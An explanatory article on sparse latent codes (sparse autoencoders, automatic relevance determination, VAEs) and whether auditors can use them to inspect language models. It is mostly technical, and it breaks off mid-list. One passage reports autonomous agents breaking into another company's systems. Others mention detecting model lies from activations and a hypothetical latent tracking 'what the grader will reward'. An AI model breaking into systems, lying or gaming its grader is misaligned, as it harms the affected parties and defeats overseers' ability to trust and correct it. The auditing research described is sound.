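# Sparse latent features and whether auditors of AI models can read them

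## What does it mean to switch off a latent, and why would an auditor want it?

A sparse latent code describes a piece of data with a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Such codes have been used in machine learning for decades. In the 2020s, researchers began to fit them to the internal states of large language models, which are also long lists of numbers, because a person can rarely tell what any one of those numbers stands for. A sparse code redescribes the same state so that, with luck, each of the few non-zero numbers stands for one thing a person can name. This interests auditors of AI models because it might let them examine what a model represents as well as what it outputs.

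A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that researchers know exactly what each neuron computes but not why the whole model behaves as it does. This makes failures hard to diagnose and safety hard to certify.

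### Rebuilding an activation from two latents

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but four are enough to show the method. Suppose the activation for one token is (2.1, 1.9, 0.1, −2.0). A sparse code describes it with eight numbers, called latents. Each latent has a fixed direction, which is a list of four numbers, and the eight directions form the dictionary. Multiplying each direction by the value of its latent and adding the results rebuilds the activation.

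| Latent | Direction | Value for this token | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | none |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 4 | (2, 2, −2, −2) |
| 7 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 | none |
| 8 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | none |
| Sum | | | (2, 2, 0, −2) |

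Six of the eight latents are off, so the number of non-zero latents, called L0, is 2 for this token. Researchers usually report the average L0 over many tokens. The sum differs from the true activation by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0), which is the reconstruction error. The error's squared length is 0.03, about 0.25% of the activation's squared length. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where x is the activation, fᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is its direction (of length one), and b is a constant offset, which is zero in this example.

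The decoder does this adding up. An encoder does the reverse, finding the eight values from the four numbers, which is harder. Direction 3 points along the third entry of the activation, but that entry is only 0.1 because the −2 from latent 6 has cancelled latent 3's contribution. Reading that entry alone would make latent 3 look off. An encoder that weights the four entries by (0, 0, 1, −1) gets 2.1, close to the right value, because those weights cancel whatever latent 6 adds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such weights together with the dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the activation by the learned weights, adds an offset and replaces every negative result with zero.

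Suppose latent 3 comes on for French text and latent 6 for mentions of a dog. A person could then read the token's state as French text about a dog, which nobody could get from the four raw numbers. But the language model itself may not represent those two properties. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, while a latent is a coordinate of a code that somebody fitted to the model afterwards, and it may not match a feature. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They leaned towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that this is slightly circular.

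### Why the neurons themselves are hard to read

Reading neurons directly would be simpler than using a dictionary, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neurons are the individual entries of an activation at a point where the network transforms each entry separately. Some respond to one recognisable thing, while those that respond to several are called polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

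The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength t, a measurement along its own direction gives t and measurements along the other two give −t/2. Replacing negative numbers with zero recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as when no feature is present. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found this in small trained networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all were common. It stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions,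 when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If language models store features this way, a code with more latents than the activation has dimensions, and only a few of them on at once, might separate the features again. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Without sparsity, there would be no way to pick out the right setting of the latents, because infinitely many settings of eight latents add up to the same four numbers. Sparsity narrows the choice, because directions 3 and 6 are the only pair in the table that adds up to (2, 2, 0, −2).

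But polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. If two features have a neuron each and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found another. They considered a single neuron that can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

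The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition without reference to neurons, as overlapping feature directions from which one decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in real language models.

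In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that neurons make a poor starting point. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, that accounts for how it matches verbs to subjects. To test each set, they replaced all other units with their average values and checked whether the model still chose the right verb form. About 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect score, and matching that took at least as many SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they measured neurons at a less suitable point in the layer and used a noisier method to pick the important ones. The new result doesn't show whether a person can read each of the 200 neurons.

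### Off for every input, or off for this one

Much of the Bayesian work on sparse codes starts from a different network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose latents are random draws. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent, the network draws a value from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the draws. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far each latent's bell curve is from a fixed prior, usually one with mean 0 and variance 1. *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (Asperti, 2018) gives the KL term for one latent as ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). This is zero for a latent with mean 0 and variance 1, which carries no information, and about 2.3 for a latent with mean 1 and variance 0.01. Training keeps a latent informative only where it reduces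 the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the KL term. A latent that is "off" in a VAE is therefore pure noise that the decoder ignores, which differs from the meaning of "off" in the table above.

Asperti trained a VAE with 16 latents on images of handwritten digits, and 8 of the latents were off for every image. The encoder gave those eight a variance near 1 whatever the digit, and generated digits looked the same after Asperti set the eight to zero. This is fixed sparsity, in which the same latents are off for all inputs. Automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method that learns a separate prior variance for each latent, also produces it. Fixed sparsity is useful for finding out how many latents a dataset needs.

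With adaptive sparsity, the set of latents that are off changes from input to input. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also illustrates this with digits, since an image of a 1 may need fewer latents than an image of an 8. In the table's dictionary, the next token might belong to a line of computer code and switch on latents 1 and 8, leaving 3 and 6 at zero. Each latent would be on for some tokens, but only a few would be on at once. This kind of code suits language models because their text covers French, dogs, computer code and court rulings, while any one token involves little of that range. Permanently deleting six of the eight latents would leave only two directions to describe every token.

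A plain VAE tends towards fixed sparsity even when adaptive sparsity would suit the data better, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in its latents. A latent that is off for some inputs still feeds random values to the decoder, which makes the reconstruction of those inputs worse. Giving the latent a decoder weight of zero prevents this, but then the latent can't contribute to the reconstruction of any input. In an SAE, a latent that is off is exactly zero and does no harm, so its weight doesn't need to be zero.

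### What an auditor would do with latents

Here, an auditor is a person or automated agent who investigates a model for undesired behaviour, knowledge or goals. Some auditors work inside AI companies, where professional standards entitle them to whatever information they need, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes. Others come from outside, and in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want them to verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, including model internals. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest.

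Developers resist such access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how limited access can be even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access helps. They trained small networks to detect lies by four language models, first from the text alone and then with more and more of the hidden layers. Only the first hidden layer they added was crucial, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the training examples. Their detectors used raw activations, so the experiment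 supports looking inside a model but is not evidence for or against sparse codes.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs labelled examples of a property that somebody has already thought of. A dictionary of latents is learned from unlabelled data, and once the latents have labels (short descriptions in words), an auditor can search them for properties of the model, including ones that nobody suspected. The latents might also give evidence of aims that the model does not state. If a latent for "what the grader will reward" became active while the model answered an ordinary medical question, the auditor would have a lead that is not in the text of the answer. Auditors also want to know what causes a model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let one work out how much each latent contributes to a particular output, and change behaviour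 predictably by changing a latent's value. An auditor could then turn the "grader" latent down and see whether the medical advice changes.

### Four claims to keep apart

Each of these uses depends on more than sparsity, the fact that most latents are off. They also involve the claims that the code recovers the features the model represents, that a person can read it, and that it explains the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and stress that showing one of these claims holds does not imply that another does.

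Sparsity is the easiest to establish because it only requires counting the active latents, but it is also easy to overrate. If a ninth direction pointing along (2, 2, 0, −2) is added to the table, one latent can rebuild the activation as well as two did. L0 falls from 2 to 1, but the code separates French from dogs less well.

Whether an SAE has recovered a real language model's features can't be checked directly, because nobody has the true list of those features. Good evaluation scores can't replace that list. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent that is off also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a more specialised latent may activate instead of a general one on some inputs, so an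 auditor who finds the "French" latent off cannot conclude that the model did not detect French.

A latent is readable if its label predicts when the latent comes on in text that the labeller has not seen. Apparent meaning is easy to find here too. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers who looked at the inputs that most strongly activate random directions found coherent patterns about as often as they did for real neurons. A code could also recover a feature that nobody can read. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that a protein-folding model may have discovered chemical structure that people do not yet understand.

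Explaining a model's behavior requires the most evidence. A model can carry information that it never uses, so an accurate label does not show that the latent affects the output. Changing the latent and watching the output is a better test, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit to a model's activations that changed its answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit. The result seemed to confirm an incorrect account of the model's ordinary reasoning.

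## How does a Bayesian prior switch off a latent for every input?

The usual Bayesian way to get fixed sparsity is automatic relevance determination (ARD). A prior is a probability distribution that describes an unknown number before anyone has looked at the data. A bell-curve prior centred on zero pulls estimates towards zero, and a narrow curve pulls harder than a wide one. ARD learns a separate width for each latent. If the best width is zero, the only possible value is zero, so the latent is off for every input.

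David MacKay and Radford Neal developed ARD in the mid-1990s to make neural networks smaller, according to *Bayesian Smoothing and Feature Selection using Variational Automatic Relevance Determination* (Liu, Saha and Liang, 2024). Bishop applied the idea to latents in *Bayesian PCA* (1998). Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by the few directions along which they vary most, and the user normally has to choose how many directions to keep. Bishop started with the largest possible number, one fewer than the number of entries in a data point, and gave each latent's column of weights its own prior variance. A latent drops out if its variance shrinks to zero, so inference determines how many latents remain. Tipping used the same kind of prior in models that make predictions, in *Sparse Bayesian learning and the relevance vector machine* (2001). Later work, which Liu and colleagues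 build on, established that the learned variances can reach exactly zero rather than only becoming small.

### The pruning rule for one weight

Suppose the data give an estimate w of a weight, and the error in that estimate has variance s². Let the prior on the true weight be a bell curve with mean 0 and variance λ. Independent variances add, so the prior implies that w follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance λ + s². The probability density of the observed w under this curve is the evidence for λ. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

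−½ [ln(λ + s²) + w² / (λ + s²)].

A wider prior makes a large w less surprising, which lowers the term containing w². It also spreads the probability over more values, which raises the logarithm. The two effects balance where λ + s² = w². Since a variance cannot be negative, the evidence is highest at

λ = max(0, w² − s²).

Statisticians call this way of choosing a prior evidence maximisation, or empirical Bayes. Once λ is known, the best estimate of the true weight is wλ/(λ + s²), which is always closer to zero than w. With s = 1, the rule gives these results:

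| Estimate w | Best prior variance λ | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 99 | 9.9 |

The weight of 0.8 is smaller than its typical error, so the rule switches it off. The weight of 3 survives but shrinks by a ninth. A prior variance of 8 makes an observed weight of 3 about 18 times as probable as a variance of 0 does, and about twice as probable as a variance of 100 does. The comparison with 100 shows that too wide a prior also lowers the evidence.

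The rule is lenient enough to keep about 32% of the weights whose true value is zero, because chance alone pushes their estimates beyond one standard error that often. Liu and colleagues therefore add a setting that raises the threshold, and choose its value by testing predictions on data left out of the fitting. Their method fits each weight to whatever the other weights leave unexplained. In a simulation with five input variables, it gave the two irrelevant ones a contribution of exactly zero. On 506 Boston housing records, it dropped three of the 13 attributes.

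A latent usually has a column of decoder weights, one for each entry of the data. If the weights in a column share a prior variance λ and an error variance s², the best λ is the average of their squares minus s², or zero if that is negative. With s = 1, a column of (3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) has an average square of 2.73, so λ is 1.73 and the whole column is kept, including the three weights of 0.8, which would be set to zero if each had its own prior variance. For a column of four weights of 0.8, λ is zero, so all four weights are set to zero and the latent can no longer affect any reconstruction.

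### A plain VAE also prunes

A plain VAE has a fixed prior with variance 1 for every latent, but its KL term, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), has a similar effect. The previous section's example, a latent with mean 1 and variance 0.01, adds about 2.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to the KL term. The mean contributes 0.5 nats and the small variance contributes 1.8. To stay on, the latent has to improve the log-likelihood of the reconstruction by more than 2.3 nats. If the decoder assumes bell-curve errors with variance s², the latent has to reduce the squared error by more than 4.6s².

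A VAE follows the same rule as ARD in the simplest case, where it has one latent, the decoder multiplies that latent by a weight w, and each data point is a single number from a distribution with mean 0 and variance V. The model predicts a variance of w² + s², where s² is the variance of the decoder's assumed noise. By the calculation above, the best w² is max(0, V − s²), so the best weight is zero if the data vary less than the assumed noise. The unused latents in Asperti's digit experiment show the same kind of pruning in a larger network.

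So a VAE already prunes without ARD, and the case for adding ARD depends on whether it prunes better.

### Relevance weights on pictures of faces

Karaletsos and Rätsch (2015), in *Automatic Relevance Determination For Deep Generative Models*, tested a prior that can switch off a latent for every input. They multiplied each latent z by a relevance weight w before it reached the decoder. Each weight has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and its own variance λ, and the weights' distribution is the same for every input. If λ falls to zero, the weight is zero and the decoder receives nothing from that latent.

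Nobody can compute the evidence exactly for such a network, so Karaletsos and Rätsch maximised a lower bound on it:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z, w)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

Here x is an image, p(z) and p(w) are the priors, and q(z) and q(w) are the network's current distributions for the latents and the relevance weights. The expectation E is an average over draws from q(z) and q(w), estimated with a single draw at each training step. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder, q(w) and all the prior variances together.

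Latents disappear because of the KL term for the relevance weights. If q(w) has mean m and variance v, this term is smallest when the prior variance is λ = m² + v, where it equals ½ ln(1 + m²/v). This is zero for a relevance weight with mean zero, whatever its variance, so training can shrink both v and λ towards zero without increasing the term. A useful latent adds to both KL terms, so it has to improve the reconstruction by more than it would in a plain VAE.

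The experiment used Frey Faces, a set of face pictures taken in similar conditions, with 1,600 for training and 365 for testing. Karaletsos and Rätsch gave the models 50 or 100 latents and networks with 200 or 400 hidden units. A higher test log-likelihood means that the model assigns more probability to pictures it was not trained on.

| Hidden units | Latents supplied | Surviving latents, plain VAE | Surviving latents, ARD | Test log-likelihood, plain VAE | Test log-likelihood, ARD |
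|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 21 | 9 | 637 | 667 |
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 8 | 653 | 687 |
| 400 | 50 | 27 | 9 | 619 | 644 |
| 400 | 100 | 26 | 9 | 547 | 667 |

The plain VAE pruned well over half of its latents in three of the four settings, but the number left ranged from 16 to 27. With ARD, 8 or 9 latents were left every time, and the test log-likelihood was higher by 24 to 34 nats in three settings. The gap of 120 nats in the last row exaggerates the benefit, because training the plain VAE was unstable there. Its best score was 627, still lower than the 667 with ARD.

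Training with ARD was slow for about 900 passes through the data, while the uncertainty about the relevance weights fell. The model then quickly pruned several latents and began to learn faster. Karaletsos and Rätsch concede that training might have settled on a poor local solution with too few latents, but they regard the high likelihoods as evidence against this. Their reply is reasonable for these pictures, but the table covers only one small dataset, and they call for more experiments with many dimensions and little data.

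They also tried an analytic variant that replaces the product of z and w with a single Gaussian (a bell curve), so that training needs one random draw instead of two. This step is mathematically wrong because their formula multiplies the two variables' probability densities instead of finding the distribution of their product. If z is close to 3 and w is close to 2, with equal small variances, their product is close to 6, but the formula gives a Gaussian centred on 2.5. The product of two Gaussian variables is also not Gaussian. For two independent standard Gaussians, its distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails.

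The variant could still prune latents, because the formula gives nearly the right answer when w is certain to be close to zero. It left 11 to 21 of them after 10,000 passes. Karaletsos and Rätsch judged that only about nine of these mattered and that training had not finished. The variant had lower likelihoods than the original ARD model in every setting.

They argue that relevance weights help readability because a user can go straight to the latents that matter. They did not test this, and they don't say what any of the eight or nine latents stood for or whether two people would describe the same latent in the same way. A shorter list is quicker to inspect, but each latent on it may be as hard to interpret as before.

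### Learning the prior variance of the latents themselves

Two later methods drop the relevance weights and learn the variance of the prior on each latent directly. *RENs* (Iyer, Bhalodia and Elhabian, 2022) puts a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, on the precision of each latent (one divided by its variance). For a useless latent, the precision grows and the variance falls towards zero. A third network, the relevance encoder, estimates the precisions from a batch of inputs and their latents. It needs a batch because a single input cannot show whether a latent is useful across the dataset.

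Iyer and colleagues counted how many latents it took to account for 95% of the total variance, and the count rose with the number of latents they supplied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 6 with 16 latents supplied and 11 with 32. On Fashion MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, it was 10 with 32 supplied and 26 with 64. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes that a program drew by varying six known factors, such as position, it was 7 with 10 supplied and 9 with 15. The count is therefore not a property of the data alone. They suggest that the random batches may not have captured the full variation in the data.

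They also compared generated pictures with real ones, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better). The new model did better than a plain VAE in all six comparisons. An otherwise identical model without the relevance encoder had a better FID than the new model in four of the six, so much of the improvement over the plain VAE came from another part of the design, a more flexible prior. The paper leaves explainable VAEs to future work and does not test whether a person can read the surviving latents.

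Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *ARD-VAE*, do without the extra network. Before each pass through the training data, they set aside 10,000 examples, encode them, and set the prior variance v of each latent to the average square of its encoded values. The KL cost for one latent becomes

½[(μ² + σ²)/v − 1 − ln(σ²/v)],

which is the plain VAE's cost when v = 1. The exact prior in their derivation is a Student's t-distribution, but with so many examples a bell curve is a close approximation.

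When v is learned, the KL penalty on a latent depends on how much information it carries and no longer on its scale. Suppose μ is 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the others, with σ² = 0.01. The average penalty is about 2.3 nats whether v is learned or fixed at 1, as in the plain VAE. If the encoder then multiplies μ and σ by ten, μ² becomes 100 and σ² becomes 1. The latent still carries the same information, but the penalty in the plain VAE rises to 50 nats. With a learned v, the prior widens to match and the penalty stays at 2.3 nats.

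Variance alone is a poor guide to relevance, since the decoder can amplify a small latent or ignore a large one. Saha and colleagues found that unused latents had low but non-zero variances and that no single cut-off worked well everywhere. They therefore score each latent by multiplying its variance by a measure of how strongly the decoder's output responds to it, and keep the latents that make up 99% of the total score.

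Over five training runs, the method kept an average of 5.8 out of 10 latents on dSprites and 6.4 out of 10 on 3D Shapes, another synthetic dataset with six known factors. These averages hardly changed when it started with 15, 20 or 30 latents, which is a clear improvement on the relevance encoder. On MNIST, where nobody knows the true number of factors, it kept 12.8 of 16 latents, and about as many when it started with 32 or 64.

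Changing the network made much more difference. With two other encoder and decoder designs, the same method kept 8.0 and 14.6 of 16 latents on MNIST. So the count depends on the network as well as the data. It also depends on a setting that Saha and colleagues tune to reach a desired reconstruction error. They describe their method as insensitive to the architecture, and it did train successfully with all three designs, whereas two rival methods that learn an on-off mask did badly with the first.

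Unlike the other ARD papers, this one reported disentanglement scores, which come close to measuring meaning because they test whether latents line up with the factors that generated the pictures. One such score, the mutual information gap, is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does. On this score, ARD-VAE averaged 0.22 on dSprites and 0.52 on 3D Shapes, against 0.20 and 0.40 for the best competing method, but the spread between training runs was larger than either difference. On a second score, the competing method did better on dSprites, with 76 against 63.

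They also varied one latent at a time to see how the generated pictures changed. For both datasets, they concluded that the surviving latents covered all the known factors. The models in these illustrations had gap scores of 0.35 and 0.84, well above the averages, so a typical run would probably look less tidy. Computing either score requires a list of the true factors, which nobody has for a language model.

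### Sparse connections between latents and outputs

The output-interpretable VAE (oi-VAE) uses a sparsity prior for another purpose, to make each latent affect only a few parts of the output (Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues, 2018, *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*). The model divides the output into groups with known names, such as the joints of a body, and gives each group its own decoder network. Each latent has a separate column of weights for each group, which it passes through before reaching that group's network. If all the weights in that column are zero, the latent has no influence on the group.

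The prior on each column is a bell curve whose variance has a gamma prior. Averaging over the possible variances turns this into a group lasso, a penalty proportional to the length of the column. At each training step, the method shortens every column by a fixed amount and sets any column shorter than that amount to exactly zero. If that amount is 0.1, a column of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and one of length 0.08 becomes zero. A network can largely avoid the penalty by making these columns very short and multiplying the result back up in its next layer, so Ainsworth and colleagues also put a prior on the later weights to discourage large ones.

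In a first test, each picture had eight rows of pixels, one of them bright. Eight latents came to control one row each, and when the model had 16 latents, it pruned the extra ones. The second test used recordings of one person walking, with 59 joint angles from 29 joints. Many latents acted on neighbouring parts of the body. One latent's three strongest connections were to the left foot, lower leg and upper leg, and another's were to the head, upper neck and lower neck. Others combined more distant parts, such as one that linked the left hand and thumb to the upper back. After training on ten recordings, the oi-VAE fit a new recording about as well as a plain VAE with 16 latents. After training on only two or five, it fit better than the plain VAE.

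In a third test, on magnetic recordings of one person's brain, Ainsworth and colleagues matched two prominent latents to known networks of brain regions. This is better evidence of readability than a count of surviving latents, because each latent comes with a list that a person can check. But the researchers did the matching themselves, with no independent readers and no predictions about new data. They also took the names from the outputs, which is harder to do with a language model because the entries of its activation don't have names before training, as joints and brain regions do.

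Ainsworth and colleagues say that sparse latents are not their goal. They argue that switching off latents does nothing to explain how a model generates data, and that compressing the code too far could make it harder to interpret. A latent in the oi-VAE affects few groups, but it can take a non-zero value for every input.

The horseshoe prior is a common alternative to the group lasso. It multiplies two scales, one shared by all the weights and one specific to each weight, and draws both from a distribution with a very heavy tail. The shared scale pulls all the weights towards zero, while the heavy tail lets individual weights stay large. *Sparse Encoding for More-Interpretable Feature-Selecting Representations in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses the horseshoe because it shrinks large values very little. The prior makes small values tiny but not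 exactly zero, so getting exact zeros takes a further step. A spike-and-slab prior puts some probability on exactly zero, but it is harder to fit because there are so many on-off combinations.

Chang and colleagues also warn against treating the outputs that a latent affects in a sparse decoder as the inputs that determine its value. Latent 3 in the previous section, for example, adds to one entry of the activation, but the encoder needs two entries to find its value. Chang and colleagues therefore placed the horseshoe prior on the encoder's weights. When they fitted 50,000 simulated records of 30 counts that were pure noise, their method connected none of the counts to a latent, while a standard method with a sparse decoder appeared to find structure in the same data.

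### What the number of survivors leaves open

ARD estimates how many latents a particular network needs to rebuild a dataset to a particular accuracy. The evidence increases when a latent makes the data more probable, whether or not a person can name that latent. In some models, mixtures of the surviving latents would fit the data equally well, which is a problem of identifiability. An auditor who learns that nine latents are enough still has to find out what each one represents.

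The latents that remain are on for every input. With ARD, the Frey Faces model switched off at least 41 of its latents, but it used the same eight or nine for every face. This can suit a language model badly. Suppose activations along some direction are 4 for the 1% of tokens that are in French and 0 for the rest. The variance along that direction is only about 0.16. If the decoder's noise variance is 0.25, the pruning rule for the simplest VAE gives the latent a weight of zero, even though the squared value on French tokens is 64 times the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.1, the latent would stay on, but it would add noise on the other 99% of tokens, which is the problem Lu and colleagues describe.

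## How do penalties and hard limits switch off latents for one input at a time?

Automatic relevance determination switches a latent off for every input or not at all. An SAE instead penalizes the value of each latent on each token. A latent for French adds no penalty on the 99% of tokens that are not French, and it can still take a large value on the rest.

### The loss and the prior behind it

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values f, and its decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

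f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + b

E and e are the encoder's weights and offsets, the columns of D are the directions in the dictionary, and b is the constant offset. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the numbers that go into it are the pre-activations. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a setting λ. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same when a latent falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so it gives training no gradient. The L1 penalty provides one because it falls with the latent's value. However, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction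 at one.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this loss as a search for the most probable code. Suppose the reconstruction errors follow a bell curve with variance s², and each latent has a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|f|/c) and has a sharp peak at zero. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of a code's probability given the activation is

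‖x − x̂‖²/(2s²) + Σ |fᵢ|/c.

Multiplying by 2s² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2s²/c, so a narrower prior means a heavier penalty. Like the Bayesian methods of the previous section, this approach combines a likelihood with a prior that favours zero. ARD averages over the possible weights to find the best prior variance, while an SAE keeps only the most probable code. The SAE's exact zeros depend on keeping only that code. A Laplace distribution puts no probability on the exact value zero, so a random draw from the distribution of plausible codes would almost never contain an exact zero.

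The loss is a sum over tokens, so the prior treats each token as independent of the ones before it and assumes the same spread of L0 at the start of a text as at the end. Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions on two language models and found both false. The number of dimensions in which activations vary rose steadily with position in the text, and the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance.

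### How the penalty shrinks the latents that stay on

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see for a latent whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. Let a be the activation's extent along that direction, and halve the squared error to keep the algebra simple. The best value of the latent minimises

½(a − f)² + λf.

The slope of this expression is f − a + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ. If a is smaller than λ, that value would be negative, which the SAE does not allow, so the best choice is zero. The rule is therefore

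f = max(0, a − λ),

known as soft thresholding. A ReLU encoder can carry it out with an offset of −λ.

Under an L1 penalty, soft thresholding with a threshold of 1 turns pre-activations of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 into 2, 0.2 and 0. A TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, gives 3, 1.2 and 0 when k = 2. Both rules switch off the third latent, but the L1 penalty also subtracts 1 from each of the other two, which is called shrinkage. Shrinkage raises the squared error from 0.16 to 2.16 and distorts comparisons between latents, since the first now appears ten times as strong as the second instead of 2.5 times. ARD shrinks large values less. Its rule turned a weight of 10 into 9.9, while soft thresholding turns it into 9.

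Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in SAEs trained at OpenAI. They froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the values rose on average, as expected if training had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, the values showed no upward bias. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on Pythia 70M, a small open model, an L1 penalty strong enough to bring L0 down to about 22 shrank the latents by up to a quarter.

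A smaller penalty weight λ would reduce shrinkage, but it would also let weak latents switch back on. In a ReLU encoder, the same offset affects both whether a latent is on and how large its activation is.

### Deciding on or off separately from size

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into two calculations. The first is a gate, which switches a latent off unless a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus an offset, is above zero. The second estimates the latent's size. The two share their weights except for a scale and an offset, so the design adds only two numbers per latent. The penalty applies only to the gate. If the gate has an offset of −1 and the size calculation has none, pre-activations of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 become 3, 1.2 and 0.

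The gate is hard to train because its output is either 0 or 1, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore set the gate's negative pre-activations to zero and apply the L1 penalty to the result. They also use these values to compute a second reconstruction error, which trains the gate to detect what is present in the activation. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the dictionary so that its shrunken values cannot distort the dictionary itself.

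Each training step of a Gated SAE takes 50% more computation than a step for an ordinary SAE, so the ordinary SAEs in the comparison were given 50% more latents. Gated SAEs still reached the same fidelity with about half as many active latents in typical settings, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. Adjusting only the sizes of the latents in a trained L1 SAE left most of the gap, which suggests that the penalty had also led training to worse directions.

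JumpReLU reaches a similar result with a single calculation. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for SAEs in which each latent has its own learned threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero. The loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its size. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others, dropping the latent at size a adds a² to the squared error and removes λ from the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 1, the example again gives 3, 1.2 and 0. In Bayesian terms, a fixed penalty for each active latent resembles a spike-and-slab prior with a very broad slab.

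Learning θ takes some care. Moving it from 1 to 1.01 changes the loss only for tokens whose pre-activation lies between those two numbers, and for any other token the gradient is zero. The average loss over all text does change smoothly, at a rate that depends on how many pre-activations fall near the threshold. The training method, a straight-through estimator, uses this fact:

1. It picks out the tokens whose pre-activation is within a narrow window around θ.
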